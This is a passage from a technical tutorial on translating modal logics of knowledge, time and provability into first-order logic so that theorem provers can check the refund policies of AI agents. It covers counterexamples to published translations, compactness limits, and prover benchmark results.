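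We can get KD45 by adding seriality, ∀x ∃y R_a(x, y), to the K45 translation. Seriality isn't a rewriting rule, but the formula is in GF2. Adding it is safe because the rewriting rules only add arrows, so any world that has an outgoing arrow keeps it.

The method fails if we change the Euclidean rule so that two steps back and one forward count as an arrow, because no finite automaton can recognise the resulting paths. We can replace the automaton with a machine that has a stack, but the translation is then no longer in the decidable fragment.

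Wilk objects that this method makes formulas much longer and doubts that it works well with several agents. Demri and de Nivelle's results answer both points. Each agent can have its own letter, and formula length depends on the size of the largest automaton rather than the number of automata. If all agents obey the same axioms and no rule connects them, their automata are all the same size.

### Nested sets instead of arrows

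Feng and colleagues also avoid frame conditions, but they do it by replacing the Kripke model. Their models build on those of Hector Levesque, who represented what a single agent knows as a set of worlds, where each world is just the set of atoms true there. With two agents, a and b, each element of a's set pairs a world with a set describing what b considers possible in that case. b's set can in turn contain sets for a, and so on to a finite depth.

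The pairs in a's set don't include a set for a itself. To evaluate K_a φ, we add a's original set to each pair as a's information. K_a φ is true if φ is true in every resulting case. Because a has the same information in every case it considers possible, axioms 4 and 5 hold without any condition on arrows.

The first-order translation has a predicate E_σ for each chain σ of agents that it needs. E_b(v, u) means that v is one of the cases b considers possible at u. E_ba(v, u) means that v is one of the cases a considers possible at u, where u is itself a case that b considers possible. The translation keeps track of the current case u and the previous case. It starts with the empty chain and leaves atoms and connectives as before. For K_i there are two clauses:

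- If σ doesn't end in i, add i to the chain and quantify over all v such that E_σi(v, u).
- If σ already ends in i, return to the previous case and quantify again over the same set of cases, using the same E_σ.

For refund → K_b K_a verified, the result is the standard translation with different predicates:

Refund(c) → ∀v (E_b(v, c) → ∀u (E_ba(u, v) → Verified(u)))

The difference appears when one agent's operators are nested directly. The formula K_1 p ∧ ¬K_1 K_1 p contradicts axiom 4. Its standard translation, with c for the current world, is

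∀v (R_1(c, v) → P(v)) ∧ ¬∀v (R_1(c, v) → ∀u (R_1(v, u) → P(u)))

This formula is satisfiable, for example by a chain of three worlds, c, v and u, with p true at v and false at u. So a prover needs transitivity as a premise to find the contradiction. The formula in the paper ends in P(v), which must be a misprint, because that version is unsatisfiable even without transitivity.

In the new translation, K_1 p becomes ∀v (E_1(v, c) → P(v)), which we abbreviate as A. For K_1 K_1 p, the outer operator quantifies over the cases v with E_1(v, c). The inner operator then returns to c and quantifies over the same cases, which gives A again. The whole formula is therefore

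A ∧ ¬∀v (E_1(v, c) → A)

The negated part requires A to be false, so the formula is contradictory without further premises. A similar calculation shows that the translation respects axiom 5.

An E atom guards every quantifier, and two variables are enough, so the output is in GF2 and satisfiability is decidable in EXPTIME. The output's length is linear in the length of the original formula if we count each predicate as one symbol. Feng and colleagues prove that a formula is satisfiable in K45 exactly when its translation is satisfiable. Given a K45 Kripke model, we can let each E_σ stand for the arrows of the last agent in σ. Transitivity and the Euclidean condition ensure that returning to the previous case gives the same set. Conversely, we can construct the nested sets from any first-order model of the translation. E_ba doesn't have to be related to E_a, because b can be wrong about what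 a believes.

The chains make standing rules harder to express. A rule stated only about the current case doesn't restrict the cases that E_ba leads to. For a single agent, ρ ∧ K_a ρ makes the rule ρ hold everywhere. With two agents, the operator has to repeat the rule under K_a, K_b, K_a K_b, K_b K_a and so on. Repeating it to the depth of the goal may not be enough, since the rule itself can require further cases. Demri and de Nivelle's translation has only one relation per agent, so a single ∀x in front of the translated rule covers every world.

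Feng and colleagues also extend their translation to first-order modal logic and identify a fragment that is decidable in doubly exponential time. In this fragment, K_a can apply only to a formula with no free variables. This excludes the rule ∀c (refund(c) → K_a verified(c)), where c ranges over customers, because c is free inside K_a. An operator with a fixed list of customers can write a separate rule for each one.

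### Two counterexamples

Wilk's thesis, an earlier version of this work, covers only K45 and leaves KD45 and S5 to future work. Feng and colleagues add clauses for both and state without proof that these clauses preserve satisfiability, but as printed, neither set does.

For KD45, the paper adds the requirement that the agent considers something possible to the translation of each K operator. At the current case c, K_1 φ becomes

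∀v (E_1(v, c) → φ at v) ∧ ∃v E_1(v, c)

This works for K_1 p, but negating the formula also negates the added requirement. For example, ¬K_1(p ∨ ¬p) is inconsistent because p ∨ ¬p is true at every world. In its translation, the part with ∀v is always true, so negating the whole leaves only ¬∃v E_1(v, c). A structure in which E_1 is empty satisfies this. The same structure satisfies the translation of ¬K_1 p ∧ ¬K_1 ¬K_1 p, so the KD45 clauses also break axiom 5.

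We can repair this by using the original K45 clauses and stating seriality separately, as ∀u ∃v E_σ(v, u) for each chain σ in the formula. A negation inside the formula then can't affect seriality, and the output stays in GF2. The nested sets we construct from a first-order model are then never empty, as KD45 requires. The K45 result doesn't depend on the faulty clauses, so its proof is unaffected.

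The S5 clauses add E_1(c, c) in place of ∃v E_1(v, c), so that the agent considers the actual case possible. They have the same problem with negation, and stating E_1(c, c) separately solves it if there is only one agent. With two agents there is another problem. The formula K_1 K_2 p ∧ ¬K_2 p is inconsistent in S5, because anything agent 1 knows is true. Its translation is satisfied by a structure with two cases, c and d, where p is true only at c. Let E_1 and E_12 relate c only to itself, and let both E_2(c, c) and E_2(d, c) hold. Then K_1 K_2 p is true at c because E_12 leads only to c, and K_2 p is false because E_2 also leads to d. (The printed S5 clauses refer back to the KD45 translation, probably by mistake, but the counterexample works on either reading.)

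This happens because nothing connects E_12 with E_2. In S5, the actual case is among those agent 1 considers possible, so at c both predicates should describe what agent 2 actually considers possible. In the refund system, a prover therefore can't derive refund → K_a verified from refund → K_b K_a verified, even though the step follows immediately from axiom T.

Replacing E_12 with E_2, doing the same for all other chains ending in the same agent, and making the resulting relations reflexive only partly repairs the translation. It rules out K_1 K_2 p ∧ ¬K_2 p but not ¬K_1 ¬(K_1 p ∧ K_2 ¬K_1 p). The second formula requires a possible case where agent 1 knows p and agent 2 knows that agent 1 doesn't, which is impossible in S5. In the translation, however, K_1 p refers to the cases agent 1 considers possible at c, while ¬K_1 p refers to those it considers possible at another case, v, and nothing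 makes these two sets equal. Making them equal would require the transitive and Euclidean conditions that the translation was meant to avoid. Demri and de Nivelle's translation is therefore the better choice for several S5 agents.

Despite these faults, an answer of "unsatisfiable" is reliable, and so is any proof. If a formula is satisfiable in KD45 or S5, we can again take a suitable Kripke model and let each E_σ stand for the last agent's arrows. The added requirements are all true in that model, so the translation is satisfiable too. But an answer of "satisfiable" may be wrong, so a contradictory policy can pass a consistency check, and a prover can report a countermodel that isn't possible in the intended logic.

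### Testing a translator

An operator can find such faults by running formulas with known answers through the translator before using it on a policy. The table below shows which of seven short formulas are satisfiable in each logic.

| Formula | K45 | KD45 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_1 p ∧ ¬K_1 K_1 p | no | no | no |
| ¬K_1 p ∧ ¬K_1 ¬K_1 p | no | no | no |
| ¬K_1(p ∨ ¬p) | no | no | no |
| K_1(p ∧ ¬p) | yes | no | no |
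| K_1 p ∧ ¬p | yes | yes | no |
| K_1 K_2 p ∧ ¬K_2 p | yes | yes | no |
| ¬K_1 ¬(K_1 p ∧ K_2 ¬K_1 p) | yes | yes | no |

The satisfiable cases matter as much as the contradictions, because a translation can also be too strong. For example, a preprint of Demri and de Nivelle's paper gives the paths for K45 as (ā\*a)\*, where the star means "repeated zero or more times". This expression includes the empty path, which amounts to adding axiom T. A translator that followed it literally would make K_1 p ∧ ¬p unsatisfiable, so the refund agent could never have a false belief. The expression should require at least one repetition of the part in parentheses.

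The test set should also include formulas from the policy's own logic. If the operator has added a principle connecting knowledge and belief, such as K_a φ → B_a φ, then K_a p ∧ ¬B_a p should be unsatisfiable and B_a p ∧ ¬K_a p should be satisfiable. It also helps to test each principle with the K operators under a negation and with at least two agents, since each of the two counterexamples to the printed clauses depends on one of these conditions.

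## Requirements that plain first-order logic cannot state

Suppose a large refund requires agent a to send the money and reviewer b to lift a hold on the account at the same moment. Either step alone causes a loss, so neither agent should act while it has any doubt that the other will act. Both must know that the customer is verified, a must know that b knows this, b must know that a knows that b knows it, and so on without end. The operator's rule is then refund → C verified, where C means "it is common knowledge between a and b that".

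*Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) gives a popular definition of common knowledge, in which everyone in the group knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. We write Both φ for K_a φ ∧ K_b φ, and Bothⁿ φ for φ preceded by n copies of "Both". C φ, which says that φ is common knowledge, is true if Bothⁿ φ is true for every n ≥ 1. In a Kripke model, this means that φ is true at every world reachable from the current one by one or more arrows, each belonging to a or b.

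Every formula Bothⁿ verified has a standard translation. But no first-order formula about worlds and arrows is equivalent to C verified.

### The compactness argument

By the compactness theorem, a set of first-order formulas is satisfiable if every finite subset of it is. This holds because there is a proof of a contradiction from any unsatisfiable set, and a proof uses only finitely many premises.

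Suppose some first-order formula χ(x) were true at exactly the worlds where C verified is true. Consider the infinite set

¬χ(x), ST_x(Both verified), ST_x(Both² verified), ST_x(Both³ verified), …

Any finite part of this set goes only up to some Bothⁿ verified. To satisfy it, we place worlds 0, 1, …, n + 1 in a row. Agent a can't tell 0 from 1, or 2 from 3, and so on. Agent b can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on. Each world also has arrows to itself, and the customer is verified everywhere except at world n + 1. From world 0, n steps reach no further than world n, so Both verified, …, Bothⁿ verified are true at world 0. One more step reaches world n + 1, where the customer is not verified, so C verified is false at world 0 and ¬χ is true.

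By compactness, some world in some model satisfies the whole set. At that world, Bothⁿ verified is true for every n and C verified is false. This contradicts the definition of C, so χ doesn't exist. Assuming S5 makes no difference, because the relations in these models are already equivalence relations.

### "Eventually"

The same argument applies to "every approved refund is eventually paid". Let R link each state to its possible successors, and suppose a first-order formula χ(x) means that a payment happens at x or after some number of steps. We combine χ(x) with "no payment now", "no payment after one step", and so on for every number of steps. Any finite part of this set is true at the start of a chain where the payment comes late enough, but no state can satisfy the whole set, so no such formula exists. Each state in the chain has only one successor, so the argument covers both "can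 eventually be paid" and "will eventually be paid". This is also why the first-order translation of dynamic logic had to leave out unbounded repetition.

An operator might add a relation Later, with axioms making it transitive and requiring it to contain R. These axioms are true of the real "later", so any proof from them is sound. But they also have models where the refund is paid only at a state later than all of the states 0, 1, 2, …, so a prover can't derive anything that depends on the payment coming after finitely many steps.

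### Preserving truth and preserving satisfiability

The compactness argument rules out any translation of C that, like the standard translation, preserves truth at each world of each model. It does not rule out a weaker translation that is satisfiable exactly when the original formula is, though perhaps in a different model with extra predicates. The marks in the previous section, which replaced the frame conditions for introspection, gave a translation of this weaker kind.

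Marks also work for common knowledge when the rule is a premise. Let R_ab(x, y) mean that a or b has an arrow from x to y, and add a new predicate Q:

- ∀x ∀y (R_ab(x, y) → (Refund(x) → Q(y)))
- ∀x ∀y (R_ab(x, y) → (Q(x) → Q(y)))
- ∀y (Q(y) → Verified(y))

The mark starts one step from any refund and spreads along every arrow, so it covers every world the rule is about. If we write the first two lines separately for each agent, the formulas are in GF2. A consistency check on a policy containing refund → C verified is then guaranteed to finish if the rest of the policy is also in GF2.

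To prove refund → C verified, we have to add its negation, which requires an unverified customer at the end of some path of unknown length. No choice of Q expresses that. The operator can instead look for an invariant, a formula that stays true along every arrow. Suppose both agents always see the same ticket, and let *ticket* mean that the ticket shows a passed check. The operator asks the prover for refund → ticket, ticket → Both ticket and ticket → verified. Together these imply refund → C verified, which the operator shows once, outside the prover, by induction on the length of the path. If the ticket travels by a message that can get lost, ticket → Both ticket is false and the proof correctly fails. The method works only if somebody can find an invariant.

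In theory, a satisfiability-preserving translation can handle goals as well. C is a special case of repetition in the program logic PDL, and Demri and de Nivelle note that a memory-efficient translation of PDL into GF2 must exist. The known method encodes the run of a Turing machine, which is useless in practice. They left open whether a translation exists that keeps the structure of the formula.

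When requirements combine common knowledge with quantifiers over customers, no computable translation into first-order logic preserves even satisfiability. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) recalls that no program can list all the valid formulas of first-order logic with common knowledge, even if every predicate takes only one argument. If such a translation existed, a prover working through the translated formulas would produce that list.

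### Provability logic

A better-behaved example is the provability logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, in which □φ reads "φ is provable". Researchers use it to model agents that decide what to do by searching for proofs about each other. Suppose a sends the money exactly when it can prove that b lifts the hold, and b lifts the hold exactly when it can prove that a sends the money:

send ↔ □lift, and lift ↔ □send

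We can prove in GL that both agents act, although it looks as if they could wait forever. GL's characteristic axiom, due to Löb, is □(□φ → φ) → □φ, so if □φ → φ is provable, φ is provable too. Let φ be send ∧ lift. If φ is provable, then send and lift are each provable, so by the two rules both agents act. This proves □φ → φ, so φ follows.

Arbital's *Provability logic* states Solovay's theorem that GL proves a formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. GL is decidable, and PSPACE-complete, even though arithmetic is undecidable.

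Axiom T holds for knowledge but not for provability. *Zero-one laws for provability logic* (2021) points out that axiom 4 follows from Löb's axiom but T does not. Adding T to GL would make it inconsistent, because T gives □⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, and Löb's axiom then makes ⊥ provable. So an operator who replaces K_a with "a can prove that" can no longer use T to derive refund → verified from refund → □verified.

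Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL is the logic of transitive frames with no infinite path of arrows. No set of first-order formulas can express this condition. If one did, we could add names c₀, c₁, c₂, … and the premises R(c₀, c₁), R(c₁, c₂) and so on. A finite chain would satisfy any finite subset of the combined formulas, so by compactness some frame would satisfy them all and so contain an infinite path, which the condition forbids. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022) avoids the problem by using a proof assistant for higher-order logic, where one can state the condition directly.

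Even so, Philippe Balbiani and Andreas Herzig published a translation from GL into K4, the logic of transitive frames, in the *Journal of Applied Non-Classical Logics* in 1994. One translation of this kind works as follows. Move negations inwards until they apply only to atoms, and leave everything unchanged except ◇ψ ("ψ is true at some accessible world"), which becomes

◇(ψ ∧ □¬ψ)

We then treat ψ and ¬ψ in the same way. The new formula requires a *last* accessible world where ψ is true. A GL model always has one, because otherwise we could move from one such world to the next forever. So if a formula has a GL model, its translation is true in the same model, which is also a K4 model.

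Conversely, suppose the translation is true in a transitive model, which may have loops. We build a tree from it, adding for each required ◇ψ a last world where ψ is true. ψ is false at every later world on that branch, so the branch never needs another world for ◇ψ. Only finitely many formulas of the form ◇ψ can occur, so every branch ends. The tree, with arrows added for transitivity, is a GL model of the original formula.

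The negation of Löb's axiom for an atom p shows the effect. It amounts to □(◇¬p ∨ p) ∧ ◇¬p, and a single world with a loop satisfies it if p is false there. The translation is

□(◇(¬p ∧ □p) ∨ p) ∧ ◇(¬p ∧ □p)

The second part requires a world v where p is false but p is true at every world accessible from v. But the first part requires p to be false at some world accessible from v. The formula is therefore contradictory, and this argument uses no condition about infinite paths.

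The guarded translation of the previous section covers K4, so the result can be translated further into GF2. Copying ψ can make the output exponentially long when diamonds are nested. *Theoremhood Preserving Maps Characterising Cut Elimination for Modal Provability Logics* uses new atoms as names for subformulas to keep a general version of the translation polynomial, and calls the logics it covers "essentially first-order". One of them is Grz, which describes the combination "true and provable" and does satisfy axiom T. Demri and Goré note in *Tractable Transformations from Modal Provability Logics into First-Order Logic* that ordinary first-order provers can then handle these logics. The operator loses direct access to countermodels, because a model of the translation may contain loops and someone has to unroll it into a tree before reading it.

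### Fixing time, or limiting it

The most common way to handle temporal requirements is to fix the structure of time. If time is the line 0, 1, 2, … and the language includes the order <, "eventually paid" at moment x is ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ Paid(y)). Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that on this line, temporal logic with "until" and its past counterpart "since" can express exactly the same properties of a moment as first-order logic with < and one-place predicates.

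Kamp's theorem takes the line of moments as given, but a general prover has only the axioms about < that it receives. No set of first-order axioms excludes a line with extra moments after all the finite ones. Let *clean* mean that no unverified customer has received a refund so far. If a run starts clean and each clean state is followed by another, the run is always clean. But this doesn't follow from first-order axioms for <, because *clean* could be true at all the finite moments and false at all the extra ones. The operator has to supply the induction as a premise or use a tool built for temporal logic. Fixing a single line also rules out branching, so the language cannot express that a refund "could still be cancelled".

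In finite-trace temporal logic, every run has a last state, and "eventually" means "by the end of the run". This suits records of an agent's tool calls, but it changes the meaning of some formulas. On an infinite trace, "always eventually idle" means that a service keeps returning to idle, but on a finite trace it requires only that the last state be idle. A run cut off between approval and payment violates a rule that payment must eventually follow approval.

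Another remedy is to limit the number of steps, as is also done when unrolling a neural agent for checking. The limit makes some requirements stronger and others weaker. "Paid within five steps" implies "eventually paid", so proving the first also proves the second, but the first may be too strong to assume. Both⁵ verified follows from C verified, so it is safe to assume in place of C verified but may be too weak to prove in its place. If the system has at most N worlds and the relations are reflexive, N − 1 steps reach every reachable world, so the limit makes the formula longer without changing what it requires.

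A limit can be exact for other reasons. *Common Knowledge in a Logic of Gossips* (2017) studies agents who exchange all their secrets in phone calls. If a and b have never called each other, then for formulas φ without negation, common knowledge between them (C φ) is equivalent to K_a K_b K_a K_b φ. No shorter iteration is enough. For example, after calls between a and c, b and c, and a and c again, a knows that b knows that a knows that c has learned a's secret, but it isn't common knowledge between a and b that c has learned it. Such results depend on how the agents communicate, so an operator would have to prove one for the refund system before relying on it.

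### Moving to a stronger logic

Second-order logic can quantify over sets of worlds as well as single worlds. C verified then becomes "there is a set Q that contains every world one step away, that no arrow leaves, and in which the customer is always verified". This is the earlier mark with ∃Q in front, so we can now negate it. Modal formulas naturally correspond to second-order frame properties, as de Groot, Shillito and Clouston note in *Duality for Constructive Modal Logics* (2026), so the language can also state the frame condition for Löb's axiom. However, second-order logic has no complete proof procedure. Proofs usually need a person working with a proof assistant, unless the models are restricted to something like the infinite trees in Hirsch's decision procedure for KARO.

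Fixed-point logic allows only sets defined by a repeated calculation. To find where C verified is true in a finite model, we start with all worlds and repeatedly delete any world with an arrow to a deleted world or to a world where the customer is unverified. C verified is true at the worlds that remain when no more can be deleted. The guarded fragment stays decidable with such definitions, in doubly exponential time, but some satisfiable formulas then have no finite model. For example, "every request has a successor, and no request has an endless chain of predecessors" is true only in infinite models, because in a finite one the successors must eventually form a loop, which gives an endless chain of predecessors.

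A policy could therefore pass a satisfiability check even if no finite-state system can obey it. *Finite Satisfiability for Guarded Fixpoint Logic* (Bárány and Bojańczyk, 2011) proved that one can also decide whether a finite model exists, again in doubly exponential time, or in exponential time for formulas of bounded width. Ordinary first-order provers don't accept fixed-point formulas, so using this logic requires special software.

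Sets are objects in set theory, so first-order formulas can refer to them. *Alternative Translation Techniques for Propositional and First-Order Modal Logics* describes a method called Box-as-Pow, in which worlds are sets and an arrow from w to v means that v is a member of w. If A is the set of worlds where φ is true, □φ is true at w exactly when w is a subset of A, so □ becomes the power set operation. The paper also gives an algebraic method that is equally general but simpler and computationally more attractive.

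One can also turn formulas into objects, as Morgan did in one of his two methods. With a predicate Thm for "is a theorem", Löb's axiom becomes a single premise:

∀x Thm(imp(box(imp(box(x), x)), box(x)))

Demri and de Nivelle observe that this approach works for every normal modal logic with finitely many axioms but loses decidability. If the prover returns a model, the model describes formulas and theorems rather than customers and refunds.

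### Actions and strategies as objects

More generally, whatever an operator quantifies over can become a sort in the translation. We started with worlds as the only sort, then added customers. For questions about what agents can achieve, we also add actions.

Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, use concurrent game models, where all agents act at once and a function τ gives the next state. Suppose a, b and a customer choose actions u, v and w. Then "a and b together can make sure that p is true next" becomes

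∃u ∃v ∀w P(τ(x, u, v, w))

In words, the group has a joint action that leads to p whatever the others do. The order of the quantifiers matters. In an example from Galimullin and colleagues, two agents move the system to a new state only if they choose the same action. The first agent has an action to match each one the second might choose, so the ∀v ∃u version is true. But no single action matches both of the second agent's choices, so the ∃u ∀v version is false and the first agent can't force the move alone.

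As with Moore's safe, having such an action doesn't mean knowing which one it is. To require that agent a knows what to do, we ask for one action that works at every world a considers possible:

∃u ∀y (R_a(x, y) → ∀w P(τ(y, u, w)))

Here w stands for the actions of all the others. This is still first-order, with K_a inside the quantifier over actions.

Long-run ability is harder to express. "The group can keep the account safe for ever" means there is a strategy, a function from states to actions, such that every run following it stays safe. This quantifies over functions, and "every run stays safe" again involves an unlimited number of steps. If the game model is finite and given, we can calculate the answer by repeating the one-step test. We first delete the unsafe states, then keep deleting any state from which the group can't force the next state to be among those left, until nothing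 changes. Galimullin and colleagues show that model checking takes polynomial time even when the language can also name states and modify the model.

One could instead add a sort for strategies and a function that applies a strategy to a state. The formulas are then first-order, but nothing guarantees that the sort contains every strategy. *A First-Order Framework for Inquisitive Modal Logic* (Meißner and Otto, 2021) describes the same trade-off for a logic that can express questions, such as whether the customer is verified. Its translation has one sort for worlds and one for information states, which are sets of worlds. If the second sort must contain all sets of worlds, the language can define the frames of GL, and compactness fails. If some sets may be missing, compactness holds. Fewer information states are harmless in that logic, because adding the missing ones doesn't change the truth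 of any formula. But leaving out a strategy can change whether a formula is true, because the missing strategy may be the only one that works.

### Knowledge, time and counterfactuals in one language

Some requirements compare whole runs. For example, an operator may want every customer who is refused a refund to know what would have led to a payment. This requirement combines time, knowledge and a counterfactual. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) translate all three into FO[<,E], a hyperlogic, which means that a formula can refer to several traces at once. Each variable stands for a position on a trace. The order < compares positions on the same trace, and E(x, y) means that x and y are equally far along their traces.

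The temporal operators get the usual clauses for a line. For knowledge, no accessibility relation is needed, because the translation computes it from what the agent has observed. K_a verified at x becomes

∀y ((E(x, y) ∧ ∀u ∀v ((u ≤ x ∧ v ≤ y ∧ E(u, v)) → Same_a(u, v))) → Verified(y))

where Same_a(u, v) means that everything a can observe is the same at u and v. So a knows the customer is verified if this is true on every trace that has looked the same to a at every step so far. This gives the agent a perfect memory and a clock, which is generous for many real agents.

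A counterfactual is about the traces closest to the actual one. In Finkbeiner and Siber's example, a trace is at least as close as another if it differs from the actual trace only where the other does too. There may be no closest trace. For example, if p is always true and we ask what would follow if p became false for good at some point, a trace where this happens later is always closer. The translation therefore uses nested quantifiers over traces instead of picking out a single closest trace.

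The paper's example is a hiring system. An applicant applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants someone for sales, and gets no offer. The applicant would have got an offer by applying for sales. If the system reveals the recruiter's preference afterwards, the applicant knows this. If the preference stays hidden, the applicant can't rule out a trace in which the recruiter wanted an accountant, and so doesn't know which change would have helped. The applicant's chances are the same in both versions of the system, but only the version that reveals the preference is explainable.

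Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check any such formula on a finite-state system. The complexity of their encoding is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the nesting of knowledge operators and counterfactuals, which they say is no worse than for knowledge and time alone. Their requirements have little nesting, but practical tools are still future work. Although FO[<,E] looks like ordinary first-order logic, its formulas are about traces with positions 0, 1, 2, …, so a general prover would again allow the extra moments that Kamp's theorem excludes.

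| Requirement | First-order? | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only if a knows the customer is verified | yes | none needed |
| Common knowledge between a and b | no | marks when it is a premise, an invariant when it is a goal; fixed-point logic |
| "Eventually" or "always" over any transition structure | no | a limit on steps; fixed-point logic |
| "Eventually" or "always" on a fixed time line | yes, using < | induction premises for a general prover, or a temporal-logic tool |
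| Repeating an action any number of times | no | a limit on repetitions; fixed-point logic |
| Provability, with Löb's axiom | frame condition is not | translation into K4 that preserves satisfiability |
| A group can force p in one step | yes, with a sort for actions | none needed |
| A group can keep p true for ever | no | repeated one-step test on a given finite game |
| Knowledge, time and counterfactuals on traces | yes, in FO[<,E] over real traces | model checking of a finite-state system |

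## Running a prover and reading its answer

The operator can now ask a prover whether the refund rule guarantees that every refunded customer is in fact verified. Most first-order provers read the format of TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a standard library of test problems. In this format the question takes three formulas:

```
fof(reflexive, axiom,
    ! [X] : r(X,X) ).
fof(refund_rule, axiom,
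    ! [X] : ( refund(X) => ! [Y] : ( r(X,Y) => verified(Y) ) ) ).
fof(goal, conjecture,
    ! [X] : ( refund(X) => verified(X) ) ).
```

Here `!` means ∀, `=>` means →, capital letters are variables and `r` stands for R_a. The prover may assume the formulas marked `axiom` and has to derive the one marked `conjecture`.

The operator can also leave the translation to a program. In the modal version of the format that Steen and Sutcliffe describe, the refund rule is written `refund => {$knows} @ (verified)`. An entry at the top of the file specifies the logic, with `$modal_system_M` for the logic with axiom T and `$modal_system_D45` for KD45. The label `axiom` marks a global assumption, such as the refund rule, and `hypothesis` marks a local one. An embedding tool then writes the first-order file, including the frame conditions.

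### A proof and a countermodel

Most provers assume that the goal is false and look for a contradiction. In this case, the assumption gives a world c where the agent issues a refund and the customer isn't verified. The proof then takes three steps:

1. By the refund rule, the customer is verified at every world that an arrow from c reaches.
2. By reflexivity, c is one of those worlds, so the customer is verified at c.
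3. This contradicts the assumption about c.

The prover prints the status `Theorem`.

For KD45, we replace the first axiom in the file with the conditions for serial, transitive and Euclidean arrows. The goal no longer follows. The status is now `CounterSatisfiable`, and a model finder can return this countermodel:

| World | refund | verified | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | true | false | u |
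| u | false | true | u |

This is the model we built by hand when we first asked whether the property follows, so the KD45 conditions don't exclude it. No smaller countermodel exists, because if there is only one world, its outgoing arrow must lead back to itself, and the proof above then applies.

The table describes a mistaken agent. At w, an unverified person asks for money, but the agent considers only u possible, where the person is verified, perhaps because it has read an outdated record. The agent pays and still obeys the rule, because K_a expresses belief under KD45.

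*Refund* is false at u, so the agent is certain that it isn't paying while it pays, which doesn't fit this story. No premise in the file rules this out. The operator can add refund → K_a refund, which makes the agent aware of its own payments, and run the finder again. In the new countermodel *refund* is true at both worlds, and the goal still fails. If no countermodel had remained, the only fault would have been the missing premise.

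Any countermodel is worth checking this way, by asking whether each entry could happen in the real system. If an entry couldn't, the operator should write down the premise that rules it out and run the prover again. If every entry could, the policy has a gap. Here the operator must either justify reflexivity or accept that the rule doesn't protect the money.

### When no answer comes back

A run can also end without a result if the prover reaches its time limit or stops with a status such as `GaveUp`. This isn't evidence for or against the goal, because the prover may have been one step from a proof, or no proof may exist.

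When a prover fails to find a proof, rewriting the question, trying another prover or adding a useful intermediate statement can help more than a longer time limit. *On the Relational Translation Method for Propositional Modal Logics* (Zhang, 2021, a reprint of a 1996 report) describes how Ohlbach and Weidenbach had tried and failed to prove ◇□p ↔ ◇□◇□p in KD45 with OTTER, a leading prover of the time. Zhang split the formula into its two implications, and OTTER proved it within two seconds.

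A finite model finder tries models with one world, then two, and so on. If the goal follows, no countermodel exists and the finder never stops, so the operator should run a prover alongside it. Zhang points out that for many propositional modal logics, one of the two will eventually give an answer. This guarantee requires that finitely many first-order formulas can express the logic's frame conditions and that every non-theorem fails in some finite model, as is the case for K, KD45, S4 and S5. The answer may still take too long to arrive, since some formulas of K are satisfiable only in models of exponential size.

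Zhang's countermodels were usually tiny, though. In 124 tests on simple formulas, OTTER proved 67 theorems, nearly all within a second, and the other 57 formulas had countermodels with at most three worlds. OTTER did worse on a harder set of 72 theorems of K, 12 of which took more than 1,000 seconds. These timings are now only of historical interest.

A finite model finder can't help if the premises have only infinite models. For example, a policy might require that every state has a later one, that "later" is transitive, and that no state is later than itself. The finder will then find no model of any size, even if the policy has obvious gaps.

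A prover can sometimes settle such a case by saturation, which means drawing every inference its method requires without reaching a contradiction. If the method is complete, this shows that the goal doesn't follow. Under the rules in Sutcliffe (2026), *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, suitable saturations count as solutions. But a saturated set of formulas is much harder to interpret as a scenario than two worlds in a table.

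### Translation against native modal provers

The main evidence on how well translation works in practice comes from Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller (2025), in *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics*. They used the QMLTP library, which has 580 problems with one modality and 20 with several. They posed each of the 580 in five logics (K, D, M, S4 and S5) and under each of three assumptions about which objects exist at which worlds. Adding the other 20 gave 8,720 problems, and each system had 60 seconds per problem.

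They translated every problem twice. The first-order version used the standard translation. The second version used higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects, so □ can be defined once as an operation on properties of worlds. The provers E, Leo-III and Vampire worked on both versions, and the model finder Nitpick looked for countermodels to the higher-order one. The competitors were MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M, which reason in modal logic directly but don't support K. Without K, 6,960 single-modality problems remain for the comparison:

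| System | Theorems proved | Goals shown not to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Best native prover | 3,338 (MleanCoP) | 1,606 (nanoCoP-M) |
| Best on the first-order translation | 3,345 (Vampire) | 1,890 (Vampire) |
| Best on the higher-order translation | 3,262 (Leo-III) | 2,385 (Nitpick) |
| Both native provers together | 3,419 | 1,645 |
| All systems using translation | 3,524 | 2,448 |
| All systems | 3,644 | 2,517 |

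Translation loses almost no proofs and helps greatly in finding countermodels, which an operator needs when a policy has a gap. The native provers were slightly ahead in S4, but Vampire was about 9 per cent ahead of MleanCoP in S5, where the tool uses the simpler condition that every world is accessible from every other. All the systems combined left 799 problems unsolved, about one in nine.

The results may not carry over to agent policies. Of the 580 problems, 80 contain no modal operator, and the tests did not include KD45. There is little evidence about several agents, since only 20 problems have more than one modality. Vampire solved 19 of these using the first-order translation.

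Native provers used to have a clear lead over translation-based ones. In a 2012 evaluation, reported in *Implementing Different Proof Calculi for First-order Modal Logics* by Benzmüller, Otten and Raths, the native prover MleanCoP proved 352 problems in S4 with the same objects at every world, while the best translation-based prover proved 261. In the 2025 evaluation, which had a much shorter time limit, the corresponding figures were 331 and 319.

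Steen and Sutcliffe report a smaller comparison on newer problems. Leo-III, E and Vampire each proved 84 of the 107 first-order theorems, which suggests that the translation affects the result more than the choice of prover does. The native prover KSP did best on the 52 propositional problems, settling 21 to Vampire's 18.

Native methods have since improved too. Goré and Kikkert (2026) combined KSP with their own prover, CEGARBox++, and the combination outperformed either prover alone, especially on large satisfiable problems. If an operator's policy has no quantifiers, such a prover is worth running alongside the translation.

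The translation route also benefits from any progress in classical provers. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that Vampire won every division of the annual competition for these provers in July 2026. One division consisted of problems where the goal doesn't follow or the premises are satisfiable. The competition has no modal division yet.

### Checking for empty success

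The status `Theorem` can be correct and still tell the operator nothing about refunds. Three further runs catch the common cases.

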